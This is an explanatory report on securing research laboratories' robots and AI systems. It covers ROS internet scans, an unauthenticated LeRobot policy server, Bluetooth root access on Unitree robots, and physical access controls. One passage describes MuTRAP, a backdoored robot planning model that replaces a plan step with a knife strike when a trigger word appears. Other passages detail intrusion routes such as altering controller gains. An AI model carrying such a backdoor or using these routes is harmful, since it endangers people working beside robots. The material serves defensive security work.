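# Securing research laboratories against unauthorised access to robots and AI systems

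## How laboratory robots and AI systems are controlled, and how outsiders reach them

A research robot is one or more computers connected to motors. Researchers program it from an ordinary workstation, send it instructions over a network, and increasingly let an AI model decide how it moves. Anyone else who can reach one of those computers may also be able to control the robot. Securing a laboratory means deciding who may read a robot's cameras, move its joints or change its software, and making sure that nobody else can. Most of the methods come from ordinary computer security, but a mistake can let an intruder move a heavy arm while someone is standing next to it.

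An *outsider* is a person or program without permission to use or change the laboratory's systems, whether in the building, nearby or online. This includes a former student whose permission ended with the project. An *unguarded laboratory* is a laboratory where at least one route to a robot or AI system has no effective check on who is using it. For example, a laboratory with locked doors and a strict firewall is still unguarded if its robot accepts set-up commands over Bluetooth from any phone in range.

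Press reports tend to call every finding in this field a hack. Often a researcher has found a weakness that nobody is known to have used. Sometimes a team has taken over a robot, with the owner's consent, to prove that the weakness is real. Neither is evidence of a malicious attack on a working laboratory.

### From an instruction to a moving motor

Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* describes a robot at Binghamton University in New York that was asked to bring an apple to a cutting board and cut it with a knife. A planner built on a large language model turned the request into short steps: find the apple, put it on the board, find the knife, grab it, cut the apple. The planner does not verify the text it receives or its own weights, the numbers set during training.

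In *MuTRAP* (2025), the Binghamton team planted a backdoor in the weights of their own robot's planning model. The model behaved normally until a request contained a trigger word. It then replaced the last step of the plan, and the robot brought a plastic knife down on a plastic hand. According to Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous*, team member Adnan Siraj Rakin considers the scenario practical because many robotics companies use models that third parties have trained. A laboratory could therefore install such a backdoor without knowing it.

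To carry out an instruction such as "grab the knife", many current systems use a second model, called a policy, to convert camera images and joint positions into movements. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used open-source library from the AI company Hugging Face that can run the policy on a separate, more powerful machine while a fast control loop runs at the robot. The client on the robot's side sends observations to a policy server and gets back a batch of upcoming actions. According to Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, the client sends a new observation when its stock of actions falls below a set threshold. Running the policy on a separate machine is useful because large policies need more computing power than most robots carry, but it puts a network connection in the middle of the control chain.

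LeRobot up to version 0.5.1 does not check who is at the other end of that connection. The policy server and the robot client also unpack incoming data unsafely, so anyone who can reach them over the network can run programs on them. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) records the flaw as *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), and VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026) rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. An April 2026 note in the NVD record from the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists a proof of concept but no attacks. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the developers planned a fix for version 0.6.0. That version came out on 7 July 2026, but its announcement, Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), does not mention the flaw. A laboratory should confirm the fix with the project before relying on the upgrade, and meanwhile keep the server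 off any network that outsiders can reach.

The actions next reach the *onboard computer*, which runs the robot's programs for perception, planning and communication. On most research robots, these programs exchange data through the Robot Operating System (ROS), which is a software framework rather than a conventional operating system. For example, one program publishes camera images on a named channel, called a *topic*, and another subscribes to that topic and publishes motor commands on a different one.

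ROS has two generations. ROS 1, which dates from 2007, uses a service called the *ROS master* to help programs find one another, and the master trusts every program that connects. *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues, 2018) reports that the designers left security out on purpose because they had no clear model of the threats and were not security experts. ROS 2 has no master. Its programs usually find one another through DDS (Data Distribution Service), a communication standard, and they authenticate one another only where someone has set up the SROS2 security tools. ROS 2 made up almost 80% of downloads in September 2024. The ROS project stopped issuing security updates for ROS 1 after 31 May 2025, so a laboratory that still runs it can no longer expect the project to repair newly found faults.

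The last computer in the chain is the motor controller. It receives a target, such as "elbow at 90 degrees", measures the actual angle, and drives the motor to close the gap. A common design, the PID controller, computes the drive signal *u* from the error *e* between target and measurement:

u = K_p · e + K_i · ∫ e dt + K_d · de/dt

The three K values, called gains, set how strongly the controller reacts to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The controller applies the formula in the same way regardless of who sent the target or chose the gains.

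Each layer acts largely on whatever the layer above passes down. Sabouri's survey of remotely controlled four-legged robots, *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), points out that authentication at one layer does not automatically extend to neighbouring layers. A password on the workstation does not stop an outsider who connects directly to the policy server. An outsider who controls the workstation also gains its authority over every layer below. *Can ROS be used securely in industry?* (2020) describes an authorised test in which the researchers took over two robots through their control stations.

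A *safety controller* is a separate device, outside the chain, that stops a robot or limits its speed, force or workspace regardless of what the main software commands. The separation is essential, so a protective function that an outsider can switch off over the same network as the motors does not count. DeMarinis and colleagues, for example, believed they could have disabled the safe mode of their own Baxter, a two-armed research robot, from a remote machine, though they did not try it.

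### The four routes in

The simplest way to reach a laboratory's robots and AI systems is to enter the room, where a person can use an unlocked workstation or open up the robot itself. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre examined the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, and found exposed connectors of the kind engineers use for debugging. Such connectors sometimes let a person access a computer without its normal login.

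The network route starts on the internet or on the laboratory's local network. In scans in 2017 and 2018, researchers at Brown University found more than 100 ROS masters reachable from the public internet. On a local network, an outsider may need only a visitor's laptop or an infected office computer. The G1 sends its DDS traffic unencrypted, according to Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* (2025), so anyone on the same network can read it.

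Short-range radio reaches through walls, and people easily forget about it because they tend to use it only once, on the day the robot arrives. Many robots receive their Wi-Fi name and password over Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE). On the G1 and several other Unitree models, the set-up program does not filter what it receives, and every unit has the same built-in key. Anyone within range can therefore gain *root access*, meaning unrestricted control of the computer's operating system. Help Net Security reports that the flaw was present in multiple versions of the *firmware*, the manufacturer's software installed on a robot and its components. ZME Science's *Cybersecurity Experts Say These Humanoid Robots Secretly Send Data to China* recounts that Andreas Makris, one of the researchers, told IEEE Spectrum that an infected robot could find and infect others nearby without human help, though he was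 not reporting that this had happened.

The manufacturer's cloud or update service is the hardest route to see from inside the laboratory, because the robot opens the connection itself. A firewall that blocks incoming traffic but allows all outgoing connections does not close this route. Help Net Security reports that the G1 sends status data to servers in China every five minutes without notifying its users, and that one of its remote-control programs does not check the identity of the service it connects to. An outsider able to intercept the traffic could pose as the manufacturer. Sabouri describes a tunnelling service on Unitree robots that kept a continuous connection to the company's servers, creating a potential way in that the operator did not know about. Third-party AI models are part of this route too, because a laboratory usually downloads and installs them as it would an update.

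A single purchase can open several of these routes. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) shows that the G1, a robot with two onboard computers, can be reached through a phone app, a Bluetooth service, DDS on the local network and several cloud connections. Someone who checks only the firewall will miss most of these routes.

### Reading, commanding and reprogramming

Outsiders who get in can have very different levels of access, the lowest of which is reading sensors. With the operators' consent, DeMarinis and colleagues connected from Brown University to Herb2, a mobile robot with arms at the University of Washington. They received about 1.5 camera images per second, along with joint angles and a three-dimensional picture of the room. Such access breaches privacy even if nothing moves, and the researchers pointed out that an attacker could also use the images to pick a dangerous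 moment to move the robot.

Sending commands is more serious. On Herb2, the team played sounds through the robot's speech program, using code that the laboratory had published. Moving the neck was harder because the robot rejected requests that did not match a file the laboratory had never released. The team asked for the file, got it, and moved the neck. Withholding the file slowed the team down but did not verify who was sending commands. The operators said afterwards that some out-of-range neck positions could have damaged the robot.

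*Reprogramming* means changing a robot's software, settings or AI model so that its later behaviour changes. If an outsider connects to a robot arm on Monday night and orders its elbow to 90 degrees, the elbow stays there only until the next legitimate command moves it on Tuesday. If the outsider instead multiplies the gain K_p by ten, the arm will respond differently to Tuesday's commands. When a researcher sends the usual command, the controller pushes ten times as hard for a given error, so the elbow overshoots, the correction overshoots too, and the arm may start to swing back and forth. Because the outsider made the change on Monday, Tuesday's log contains only commands from people with permission to send them.

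In a test on their own Baxter robot, DeMarinis and colleagues found that they could change its settings over the internet. They concluded that altered gains could make its arm oscillate unexpectedly, but they do not report whether such a change would survive a restart. They could not view the robot's cameras because a router blocked the connections needed to read from them. An outsider may therefore be able to change a robot's settings even without being able to see through its cameras.

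Other changes can last longer. An intruder with root access to a G1 can keep control by changing passwords or adding remote accounts, Help Net Security reports. Makris described malicious software in the start-up routine that could survive reboots and quietly prevent the owner from installing new firmware. A backdoor in a planning model may be even harder to notice, because the robot passes ordinary tests until someone uses the trigger word.

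### Why laboratories are weakly secured

People don't have to be unusually careless for this to happen. The fullest account of the organisational causes is *Cybersecurity for Research* (LaSalle, Howell and Martinez, 2023), an August 2023 draft report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It draws on written comments and on conversations with more than twenty research institutions. The draft groups the replies into themes without counting them and covers university research in general, not robotics, so it is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often.

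A company can enforce one set of IT security rules centrally, but LaSalle and colleagues found that this model does not carry over well to universities, where many separate groups run their own equipment. Some grant agreements require authentication that some research equipment cannot support, and some hold the lead researcher responsible for physical access to rooms they have no authority over. Complying with such rules takes effort and may not reduce the lab's actual exposure.

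Laboratories get money and staff for particular projects, and grants often do not cover securing equipment during the work, let alone afterwards. Front-line security falls to research staff, including graduate students and outside partners who may soon leave. The Brown group, for example, opened a path through its router to work remotely with its own Baxter robot, did not close it when the project ended, and left the robot reachable from the internet for several months. Herb2 showed up as exposed because the scan happened to coincide with an important demonstration.

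When a whole group shares one login, removing a former member's access means changing the password for everyone, and the logs cannot show who did what. The NIST draft does not discuss shared accounts, and there is little evidence of how common they are in robotics. Sometimes the manufacturer imposes a shared login. Baxter robots, for example, came with a publicly known username and password that their owners could not change. DeMarinis and colleagues knew of no Baxter compromised through that login.

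Much of the code is experimental too, and it tends to stay in use after the experiment. For example, a researcher reported the LeRobot flaw in December 2025, and the developers replied in January that the code needed an almost complete rewrite. According to The Hacker News, Steven Palma, the project's technical lead, said the team had paid little attention to securing LeRobot for deployment because people had so far used it mostly for research and prototypes. The hardware has also become cheap. Cadene and colleagues put the parts for one supported arm at about €225, so a student can buy them without anyone responsible for security hearing about it.

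Roboticists seem to know that their robots are poorly protected. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) reports a survey of ROS users, one of a series run between 2019 and 2021, in which 73% thought they had not invested enough in protecting their robots. Network assessments and security audits took place in only 26% of cases. Only 52 people replied, and they were probably more interested in security than the average user, so the situation at the time may well have been worse. More guidance alone is unlikely to fix this, because the institutions that responded to NIST said that culture, budgets and staffing held them back more than a shortage of security advice.

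## Finding what can be reached from the internet

The Brown researchers did not know that two of their own robots, the Baxter and a drone, were open to the internet until their worldwide scan found them. A laboratory can catch such mistakes with less effort by keeping a list of its machines and regularly testing which of them can be reached from the internet.

### Making an inventory

The list should include the robots, their onboard computers, the workstations that control them, and any notebook or model servers. A notebook server lets people write and run code through a web browser, so an outsider who gets into one can usually run programs on the machine that hosts it. A model server runs a trained AI model for other computers, as the LeRobot policy server does for a robot. People can easily start either kind of server for a short task and then forget to shut it down.

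A single robot may need several lines. The G1 has two onboard computers, and a robot with both a cable and a Wi-Fi connection usually has a separate address on each. Every line should name a person who still works in the laboratory. It should also give the machine's location, network name, addresses and software versions, and the services it should be offering. Part of an inventory might look like this (the entries are invented):

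| Machine | Person responsible | Address | Services it should offer | Who should be able to connect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot, wired connection | Ana | Fixed, laboratory network | ROS master, remote login | The robot's workstation |
| Mobile robot, Wi-Fi | Ana | Changes, campus Wi-Fi | None | Nobody |
| Workstation for AI models | Ben | Fixed, laboratory network | Policy server, notebook server | Laboratory members; notebooks also from home until 30 November |
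| Student's laptop | Chloe | Changes, campus and home | ROS master during experiments | Nobody else |

The third row has an end date because temporary access tends to become permanent. A similar date might have prompted the Brown group to close the path to its Baxter when the project ended.

Laptops are easy to miss when looking for machines that can be reached from the internet. DeMarinis and colleagues found one machine name at three internet addresses, one in a university laboratory, one elsewhere in the same university, and one with a home internet provider nearby. It was probably a laptop that somebody had carried home, although two machines can share a name. Brown University's *ROS Internet Mapping Project*, the web page that accompanied the research, advises people who run ROS on a portable computer to keep track of when ROS is running as they move between networks.

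The inventory also helps a university respond to warnings from outside, such as those the Brown team sent to the owners of the systems it had found. The university can act much faster if it can match an internet address to a machine and a person.

### Checking from inside and outside

Testers should talk to the network administrators before sending any packets, because a scan looks like the first stage of an attack and may set off alarms. The administrators also know which firewalls sit between the tester and the robot, and without that knowledge the results are easy to misread.

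Unexpected traffic can crash the software that controls a robot, so someone should cut the power to the motors before the test, or at least stand by the emergency stop.

The best place to start is the machine's own operating system, which can list every program waiting for a connection and the *port* (a numbered channel for network traffic) each one is using. The list also shows whether each program accepts connections from other computers or only from the same machine. A policy server that accepts connections from anywhere is much more exposed than one that accepts them only from its own machine.

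The tester should next scan the laboratory's whole address range from a second computer on the same network. Scanning only the addresses in the inventory would miss machines that nobody wrote down. A ROS master normally uses TCP port 11311. Rosbridge, a program that connects ROS to web pages, normally uses port 9090. Rosbridge's access controls are optional, and in 2018 they were off by default.

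The outside test needs a connection that does not belong to the university, such as a home line or a rented cloud server. The tester must switch off any VPN (an encrypted link into the university's network), because otherwise the test would come from inside the network. In many laboratories, the machines share one public address through a router, which is called network address translation (NAT). The tester then scans the router's public address, and any open port may lead to a machine inside.

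A laboratory may also have addresses under IPv6, the newer of the two internet addressing systems. Devices often have their own public addresses under IPv6 even where they share one under the older system, IPv4, so addresses under both need testing.

A response from a port shows only that some program accepted a connection. The tester should then open the service from a computer with no saved passwords and check whether it requires a login. A notebook server that requires a login does not leave the laboratory unguarded just by being reachable, but a ROS 1 master does, because it accepts requests from anyone without authentication.

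ROS 2 is harder to test. It has no master on a well-known port, and DDS normally uses UDP, which sends data without first opening a connection. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* explains that a DDS network can use any of tens of thousands of ports, and that even a valid message to the right port may get no reply unless it contains correct return-address information. In laboratory tests, trying four UDP ports (7400, 7410, 7411 and 7412) was enough to detect all six DDS products examined, but only where developers had kept the default settings. For a ROS 2 robot, the machine's own list of open ports is therefore better evidence than a scan that gets no reply.

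Another useful check is to look up the university's addresses in Censys or Shodan, two search engines that continually scan the internet and store what they find. The lookup sends no traffic to the robot. But the engines miss some services, particularly those of unusual software. Durumeric et al. (2025) estimate that Censys, their own engine, covers 98% of IPv4 services on the ten most common ports at any given time, but only 62% across all ports. Robot software tends to use less common ports. In early 2018, Shodan did not report on the ROS master port.

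Search results can also be out of date. In *aztarna, a footprinting tool for robots*, Mayoral Vilches, Olalde Mendia and colleagues (2018) looked up industrial routers, which some companies use to reach robots for maintenance. Shodan listed 61,265 routers from four manufacturers, but only 26,801 still answered, probably because many of the others had changed address. About a third of those that answered had a default password or none. The team found this by trying default passwords on other people's equipment. A laboratory should try them only on devices it owns.

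### The Brown University scan

The best-known measurement of exposed research robots is now more than eight years old. In December 2017 and January 2018, DeMarinis and colleagues searched the public IPv4 internet three times for ROS masters, covering roughly 3.7 billion addresses each time. Each scan had four stages, and each stage contacted fewer machines than the one before:

1. The scanner asked every address to open a connection on port 11311.
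2. It tried a high-numbered port that is normally closed. Some machines answer on every port to frustrate scanners, and this step removed them.
3. It sent an ordinary web request. A ROS master responds with a particular error code, so this step removed other kinds of program.
4. It asked the remaining machines for the names of their topics, services and settings, as well as the ROS version and any stored description of the robot.

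The team did not subscribe to any topic during the scans, so it saw no camera images, and it did not try to move anything. Each scan was spread over seven weekdays and covered addresses in scrambled order to avoid flooding any one network. A web page at the scanner's address explained the project and how to opt out. The team received only one request to stop, an automated one from an organisation's network, and complied.

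The researchers sorted the systems by the names of their topics. They counted a system as a robot if the names pointed to at least one sensor and at least one moving part and nothing suggested a simulator.

| What the topic names suggested | Scan 1 | Scan 2 | Scan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Simulation | 37 | 32 | 21 |
| ROS running with nothing connected | 37 | 29 | 26 |
| Sensors only | 24 | 28 | 18 |
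| Moving parts only | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Recognised services only | 11 | 8 | 12 |
| Unclear | 14 | 11 | 10 |
| **Total** | **144** | **122** | **102** |

The systems were in 28 countries, and more than 70% had addresses belonging to universities or research institutions. The three totals cannot be added because many machines appeared in more than one scan.

The number of robots is much less certain than the number of ROS systems. The team read names but did not check for hardware, so a topic called "camera" might not have been connected to a camera. The search terms may also have missed some real robots, because researchers invent their own names for moving parts more often than they do for cameras. DeMarinis and colleagues point out that systems without robots were also a risk, because an outsider might exploit a fault in a ROS program to take over the computer running a simulation.

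The scan measured exposure rather than attacks. The team also set up one computer to listen on port 11311 and record who connected, but the only connections came from the team's own scanner. The researchers acknowledge that a single listener is weak evidence about the whole internet. Brown University also reported knowing of no attacks on ROS systems in the wild at the time.

### Baxter and Herb2

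The researchers tested two of the robots they had found, because a list of topic names does not prove that a stranger can move a robot. Their own Baxter was behind a NAT router, which normally blocks connections from outside, but a forgotten rule forwarded traffic on port 11311 to the robot.

The router blocked the cameras but not the commands because, in ROS 1, the program that receives data opens the connection to the program that sends it. To read Baxter's camera, the researchers' computer had to connect inward on ports that the router had not forwarded, so the connection failed. When the researchers published commands, the robot was the receiver, so it connected outward to their computer and the router let it through. They changed the picture on the screen that serves as the robot's face and found that they could also publish joint angles. Someone who had tested this robot only by trying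 to watch its camera over the internet would have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

The second robot was Herb2, at the University of Washington. According to Brown University, Stefanie Tellex, a roboticist on the team, asked Siddhartha Srinivasa's group there to leave some of Herb2's functions online for a test. The team lacked the file for the robot's neck. It also had a small problem with the robot's network name, which it solved on its own computer without touching the robot.

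The Herb2 test is good evidence that an open ROS master can give a stranger control of a real robot, but weaker evidence about how many of the other robots an outsider could have moved. Herb2's owners had agreed to help, and without their file the team would have had to reconstruct the format of the neck command. Many robots, however, use standard, public interfaces and need no such file. Herb2's settings also listed controllers for its arms, but the arm programs did not seem to be running during the scan, so the test does not show whether an outsider could have moved the arms on another day.

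Exposure matters even when a robot is too weak to hurt anyone. The scan also found what appeared to be equipment for studying fruit flies, in which motors use a magnet to move a dummy fly. The researchers thought it was too small to injure anyone, but an outsider could have disrupted the experiment and perhaps harmed the live flies.

### Later counts of robots

Mayoral Vilches and colleagues, at the Spanish company Alias Robotics, soon ran their own search with an open-source tool called aztarna. They scanned the whole IPv4 internet twice, taking about a week each time, and found 56 ROS systems in the first scan and 106 in the second. They classed 36 of the 106 as real, 17 as simulations and 53 as empty. The United States had 52 systems and South Korea had 16.

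Aztarna's count of 36 real systems is hard to compare with Brown's count of robots, because aztarna sorted its results into only three categories and had none for a lone camera or another partial system. Brown's first scan found 70 systems that were neither empty nor simulated, and the team called only 19 of them robots. The 36 systems are therefore not evidence that the number of exposed robots had doubled or tripled since the Brown scan. The totals are easier to compare, and the total from the second aztarna scan falls within the range that Brown found.

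*Understanding the Internet-Wide Vulnerability Landscape for ROS-based Robotic Vehicles (Short)* (2024) reports newer scans of the whole IPv4 internet, which found over 190 exposed ROS systems on average, nearly 60% more than the Brown scans. Most of the increase seems to come from robot vacuum cleaners, and without them the number is close to the old one. Six years of warnings had apparently made little difference to the other systems. Nobody appears to have published a comparable scan in 2025 or 2026, so the current number is unknown.

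All of these searches looked for the ROS 1 master and would have missed a robot running only ROS 2. The nearest equivalent for ROS 2 is a search for DDS. Maggi, Vosseler and colleagues, in *A Security Analysis of the Data Distribution Service (DDS) Protocol*, sent DDS discovery messages across the IPv4 internet for a month and got answers from 643 hosts in 34 countries. Universities and research centres were the largest group, at 45% of the hosts. The work dates from around 2021, when ROS 2 was much less common than it is now.

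These 643 are not necessarily all robots, because DDS also runs in telecommunications equipment, power plants and air-traffic control. Seven of the leaked internal web addresses, for example, pointed to equipment on the network of a Swedish internet provider. The researchers chose not to probe further, partly because they might have disturbed a machine connected to the physical world.

The researchers had good reason to be careful. In a separate experiment on their own TurtleBot3, a small research robot, they sent a malformed message that crashed RTI Connext DDS, one of the DDS products. The robot then failed to notice obstacles in time to stop. Version 6.1.0 fixes the fault, which is listed as CVE-2021-38435. At least 68 of the exposed hosts were running an outdated version of some DDS product. The true number was probably higher, because most of the responses did not include a version.

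### Research computers

The inventory also includes the computers around the robots, and the evidence about them is much more recent. *45% of Top American Research Universities Expose Computing Infrastructure* (Cheek, 2026) reports a study by the security company Flare, which found at least one research computing service reachable from the internet at 65 of the 146 US universities in the highest category of research activity. The data cover 28 June to 28 July 2026 and come from a commercial search index, so Flare did not contact the machines itself.

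The finding is less alarming than the headline. Flare counted web portals for computing (including notebook servers), file-transfer machines, network-measurement machines, research archives, monitoring and accounting tools for computing clusters, and remote server-management interfaces. It did not count robots, and its list has no category for servers that run AI models. Universities deliberately put some of these services on the open internet so that colleagues elsewhere can send large files or measure a connection. Most of the portals required a login. Cheek says the study does not show that anyone could break into these systems.

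The monitoring tools are more worrying. Flare found 711 copies of Prometheus node exporter, a program that gives out information about a computer without asking for a login. Its designers expected people to run it only on an internal network. Of the 711 copies, 504 were in North America. All but one revealed the exact version of the operating system's kernel, which an outsider could use to work out which security fixes the machine was missing. Two institutions accounted for 339 of the copies, so a few configuration decisions may explain much of the total.

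Flare also found remote-management interfaces at 48 North American organisations. These let an administrator switch a server on or off and use its console even when the operating system is not running, which makes them attractive to an intruder. Flare examined 18 security certificates from one manufacturer's interfaces, and none had expired. Cheek takes this as a sign that people were still maintaining the machines and that a network change had exposed them. If so, the laboratory has to repeat its outside test whenever the network changes, as well as keep its equipment up to date.

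Exposure was most common at the universities that do the most research. It fell from 45% in the top category to 1% at colleges that mainly teach undergraduates, and Flare found none among 158 community colleges and government bodies on the same networks. Cheek attributes this pattern to some colleges having no computing cluster to expose. That is plausible, but it means the figures don't show which universities are more careful with the equipment they have.

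Small differences in method can greatly change such counts. Flare's *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* compares four recent counts of internet-connected industrial controllers from the manufacturer Rockwell Automation, which ranged from 1,610 to 4,148, partly because some covered the whole world and others only the United States. Flare argues that none of them was wrong. In a notice about the attacks behind that article, the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency recorded incidents at utilities in at least seven states from late July 2026. The incidents involved utilities rather than research laboratories, but they show that attackers do target exposed machines that control physical equipment.

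### How often to scan

Many research robots are on for only a few hours at a time, so a scan can miss them. DeMarinis and colleagues matched systems between their three scans, mostly by machine name. They found 41 in all three scans and 48 in two, and saw the rest only once.

Suppose a robot is online for three hours a day. A single probe at a random time has a 3/24, or 1/8, chance of catching it. If a tester sends *n* probes at independent random times, the chance that at least one succeeds is

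P = 1 − (1 − 1/8)^n

One random probe a day for a week has a 1 − (7/8)^7, or about 61%, chance of finding the robot at least once. This leaves a 39% chance that the tester sees nothing, even though the robot was exposed every day. The tester needs 23 probes to raise the chance of finding it above 95%. The same arithmetic suggests that three worldwide scans, each probing an address once, would have caught such a robot only about a third of the time. The published counts may therefore be well below the number of robots that were exposed at some point.

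The formula holds only if the probes are independent. An automatic scan that runs at three o'clock every night will never find a robot that is online only in the afternoon. A laboratory can do better than random probing because it knows its own timetable. If the robot is online for three hours without a break, probing once every three hours will catch it. It is simpler still to run the outside test while the robot is doing its normal work.

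A clean scan means that nothing answered at the tested addresses and ports when they were scanned from one place at one time. If the robot was on and the tester covered all its public addresses and TCP ports, a clean result is strong evidence against a forgotten forwarding rule like Baxter's. It is much weaker evidence that ROS 2 is unreachable, because a DDS program may not reply to the scan. The scan also cannot detect a connection that the robot opens itself, such as the tunnel on some Unitree robots, or an outsider who is already on the internal network. The laboratory should repeat the test after every router change, new robot or public demonstration, and when a project ends.

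## Controlling physical access to robots and computers

A laboratory can pass every network security test and still leave its robots accessible to anyone who walks in. Someone alone in the room for ten minutes may be able to use a robot without the faulty program or working password that a remote intruder would have to find.

### What a person in the room can do

The simplest way for an intruder to gain access is to use an unlocked workstation, which gives them all the permissions of the person logged in. An industrial arm usually also has a *teach pendant*, a handheld unit for moving the arm and writing its programs. If the pendant is switched on and has no password, the intruder can change a program without using the workstation.

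Service ports can give deeper control. *Industrial robot ransomware* (2019) describes malicious software that researchers wrote as a demonstration for the UR3, a small robot arm made by Universal Robots. A flaw listed as CVE-2019-19626 lets anyone who plugs a prepared USB stick into the pendant run programs with root access. The control box has more USB ports inside and can be opened with ordinary tools. Owners should ask the manufacturer which software versions have the flaw, and keep strangers away from the ports in the meantime. The researchers also found the robot's safety controller easy to reach, and expected that malicious software there could damage the robot beyond repair, though they did not test this. A safety controller therefore needs physical protection as well as separation from the network.

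Like the UR3, Baxter and the humanoid Pepper have exposed ports, according to *Introducing the Robot Security Framework (RSF)* (2018). The paper cites work by Cerrudo and Apa, who demonstrated attacks through USB, Ethernet and power connections.

A person can also bypass the operating system's login by starting the computer from a USB stick or moving its disk to another machine. On some devices, a reset button restores the factory password. An intruder with more time could swap a storage card or the whole onboard computer. Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023) warn in *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (NIST SP 800-82 Revision 3) that people who can touch a computer that controls physical equipment can often get into its software too.

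### Documented break-ins

There appears to be no public report of an intruder reprogramming a research robot in person, and the documented cases are mainly thefts. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a careful intruder might leave few signs.

The Daily Princetonian (2024) reported that in October 2024 someone took six Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics cards, worth about $10,800 in total, from Princeton University's Vision and Learning Lab. UC Davis' *Arrest in Campus Burglaries* describes an overnight burglary in which a suspect filled a university vehicle with property, including high-end research drones. Police found the vehicle through its GPS and recovered the drones, along with keys previously reported stolen. A thief with time to remove six graphics cards also has time to copy a disk or change a setting, so after a theft a laboratory should check the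 machines left behind.

Swapped parts can go unnoticed for a long time. Tom's Hardware's *US Customs supervisor busted for stealing Core i7 CPUs* reports a 2026 criminal case against a US border official accused of taking processors, memory and disks from at least 46 government computers and replacing them with inferior ones. The official allegedly traded in processors over 14 months, despite a written order not to move computers or their parts. Although these were not laboratory machines, the case suggests that a person with a valid badge can open dozens of computers before anyone intervenes.

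Robots can also be stolen and later recovered. In September 2026, thieves drove off overnight with two test trucks belonging to PlusAI, a self-driving company in California, and abandoned them nearby. According to Dagens PS's *Stal Nvidia-lastbilar från AI-bolag*, the thieves were probably looking for Nvidia chips but found about nine tonnes of sand, which the company used to simulate a load. The article mentions no tampering, but an external inspection cannot show whether a recovered vehicle's software has been changed.

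### Doors, visitors and nights

An electronic lock with personal badges keeps out most strangers. It also lets the laboratory cancel one person's access without affecting anyone else, whereas a stolen metal key works until someone changes the lock. The UK National Protective Security Authority's *User Guide on Automatic Access Control Systems* (2024) lists further advantages: badges can expire automatically, the system records events, and an alarm can sound when a door stays open too long.

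Such a system takes continuing work, because someone has to issue badges, deal with deliveries and arrange repairs. It also fails in everyday use, for example when a student props the door open while moving equipment, a colleague lends out a badge and the log then records the wrong person, or a stranger follows a badge holder in (tailgating). NPSA points out that a door system alone cannot keep out someone an authorised person is helping, and that operators start to ignore alarms that go off regularly.

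ProtectUK, a UK police guidance site, says staff should feel able to challenge anyone without the correct pass. This is hard for a new student facing a confident stranger. It is easier to ask whom the stranger has come to see and then walk with them to that person.

The laboratory also has to choose whether the door unlocks in a power cut (fail-safe) or stays locked (fail-secure). In both cases, people must be able to get out without the badge system. A fail-safe door also lets people in, which is one reason to also lock up important equipment inside the room.

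Each visitor should have a named host, who will need to set aside time for the visit. Visitors are no longer escorted if the host leaves the room, for example to take a phone call. Escorted visitors should not get a badge that opens doors. NPSA's *Shared Workspaces*, which covers shared laboratories, also recommends escorting cleaners and contractors in private work areas. Stony Brook University's *Research Physical Security Baseline* tells researchers to secure sensitive information before tours, demonstrations and maintenance. In a robotics laboratory, that should include locking the workstation and logging out of the pendant.

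Fewer badges should work at night, when fewer people are around to notice a stranger. This restriction is inconvenient for students who prefer to work late, and it tends to weaken before deadlines, when people ask for exceptions. Each exception needs an end date, like the temporary access in the inventory.

Cameras usually record intruders without stopping them. Deccan Chronicle's *Burglars Stole 60 Laptops From Tech College on UoH Campus* describes a weekend burglary in Hyderabad, India, in February 2026, in which someone apparently disconnected the classroom camera. The loss was discovered on Monday morning, when an administrator noticed that the camera was not working. An alert for a lost camera signal might have brought someone there sooner if anyone had been on duty to receive it.

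### Cabinets, ports and logins

Locked cabinets protect equipment from people who need to be in the room but don't need to open a control box. Stouffer and colleagues recommend them especially where a USB port or power button can't be disabled in software. Researchers who change sensors every week will find the lock annoying and may leave the key on top of the cabinet. A cabinet also doesn't protect a machine from someone who can reach it by network or radio, such as over Bluetooth from the corridor.

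*Introducing the Robot Security Framework (RSF)* includes a physical check of the robot itself. The tester opens every unlocked door, then the locked ones, and looks for components and internal cables. The tester also checks whether the ventilation holes are wide enough for someone to reach the communication ports inside. When researchers need to connect a USB stick or laptop, Stouffer and colleagues advise scanning it for malicious software first.

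A screen lock stops a passer-by from using the session of someone who has stepped away. It can also interrupt a researcher who is watching an experiment, and people who find it irritating turn it off. A longer delay on the robot's workstation, combined with a habit of locking it by hand, is more likely to stay in use. The lock does not stop programs already running or prevent someone from restarting the computer.

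Individual accounts avoid the problems of a shared login, but they take time to set up, particularly when a group is used to keeping all its code in one place. They also achieve little if everyone knows the administrator's password. If a robot has only one login, as Baxter did, the laboratory can restrict physical access to it and keep a signed record of who used it.

Disk encryption makes a disk unreadable without a key. It protects the data if a thief removes the disk or starts the computer from a USB stick, and it still works after the machine has left the building. It does not help while the computer is running with the disk unlocked.

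The main drawback of disk encryption is that someone has to type a passphrase each time the computer starts. If the power fails overnight, a training run stays stopped until a person arrives. Many computers can instead keep the key in a security chip and unlock the disk automatically. A thief who takes the whole computer can then start it normally, so protecting the data depends on the login and the security of the start-up process. The laboratory also needs a recovery key stored elsewhere, because forgetting the passphrase can mean losing the data. Encryption does not stop an intruder from erasing the disk or fitting another one, though secure boot addresses part of this problem.

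### Mode keys, pendants and power

Many industrial robots have a switch that selects between running a finished program and moving the arm by hand to teach it a new one. ISO 10218-1:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, calls for a selector that locks in each position, for example with a removable key, according to ANSI, the American standards institute. Access codes can replace the key. The Robot Report notes that this edition also added safety-related cybersecurity requirements, so an older arm may not meet them. ISO (2025) excludes service robots that the public can reach, and a mobile robot or humanoid may have no mode switch.

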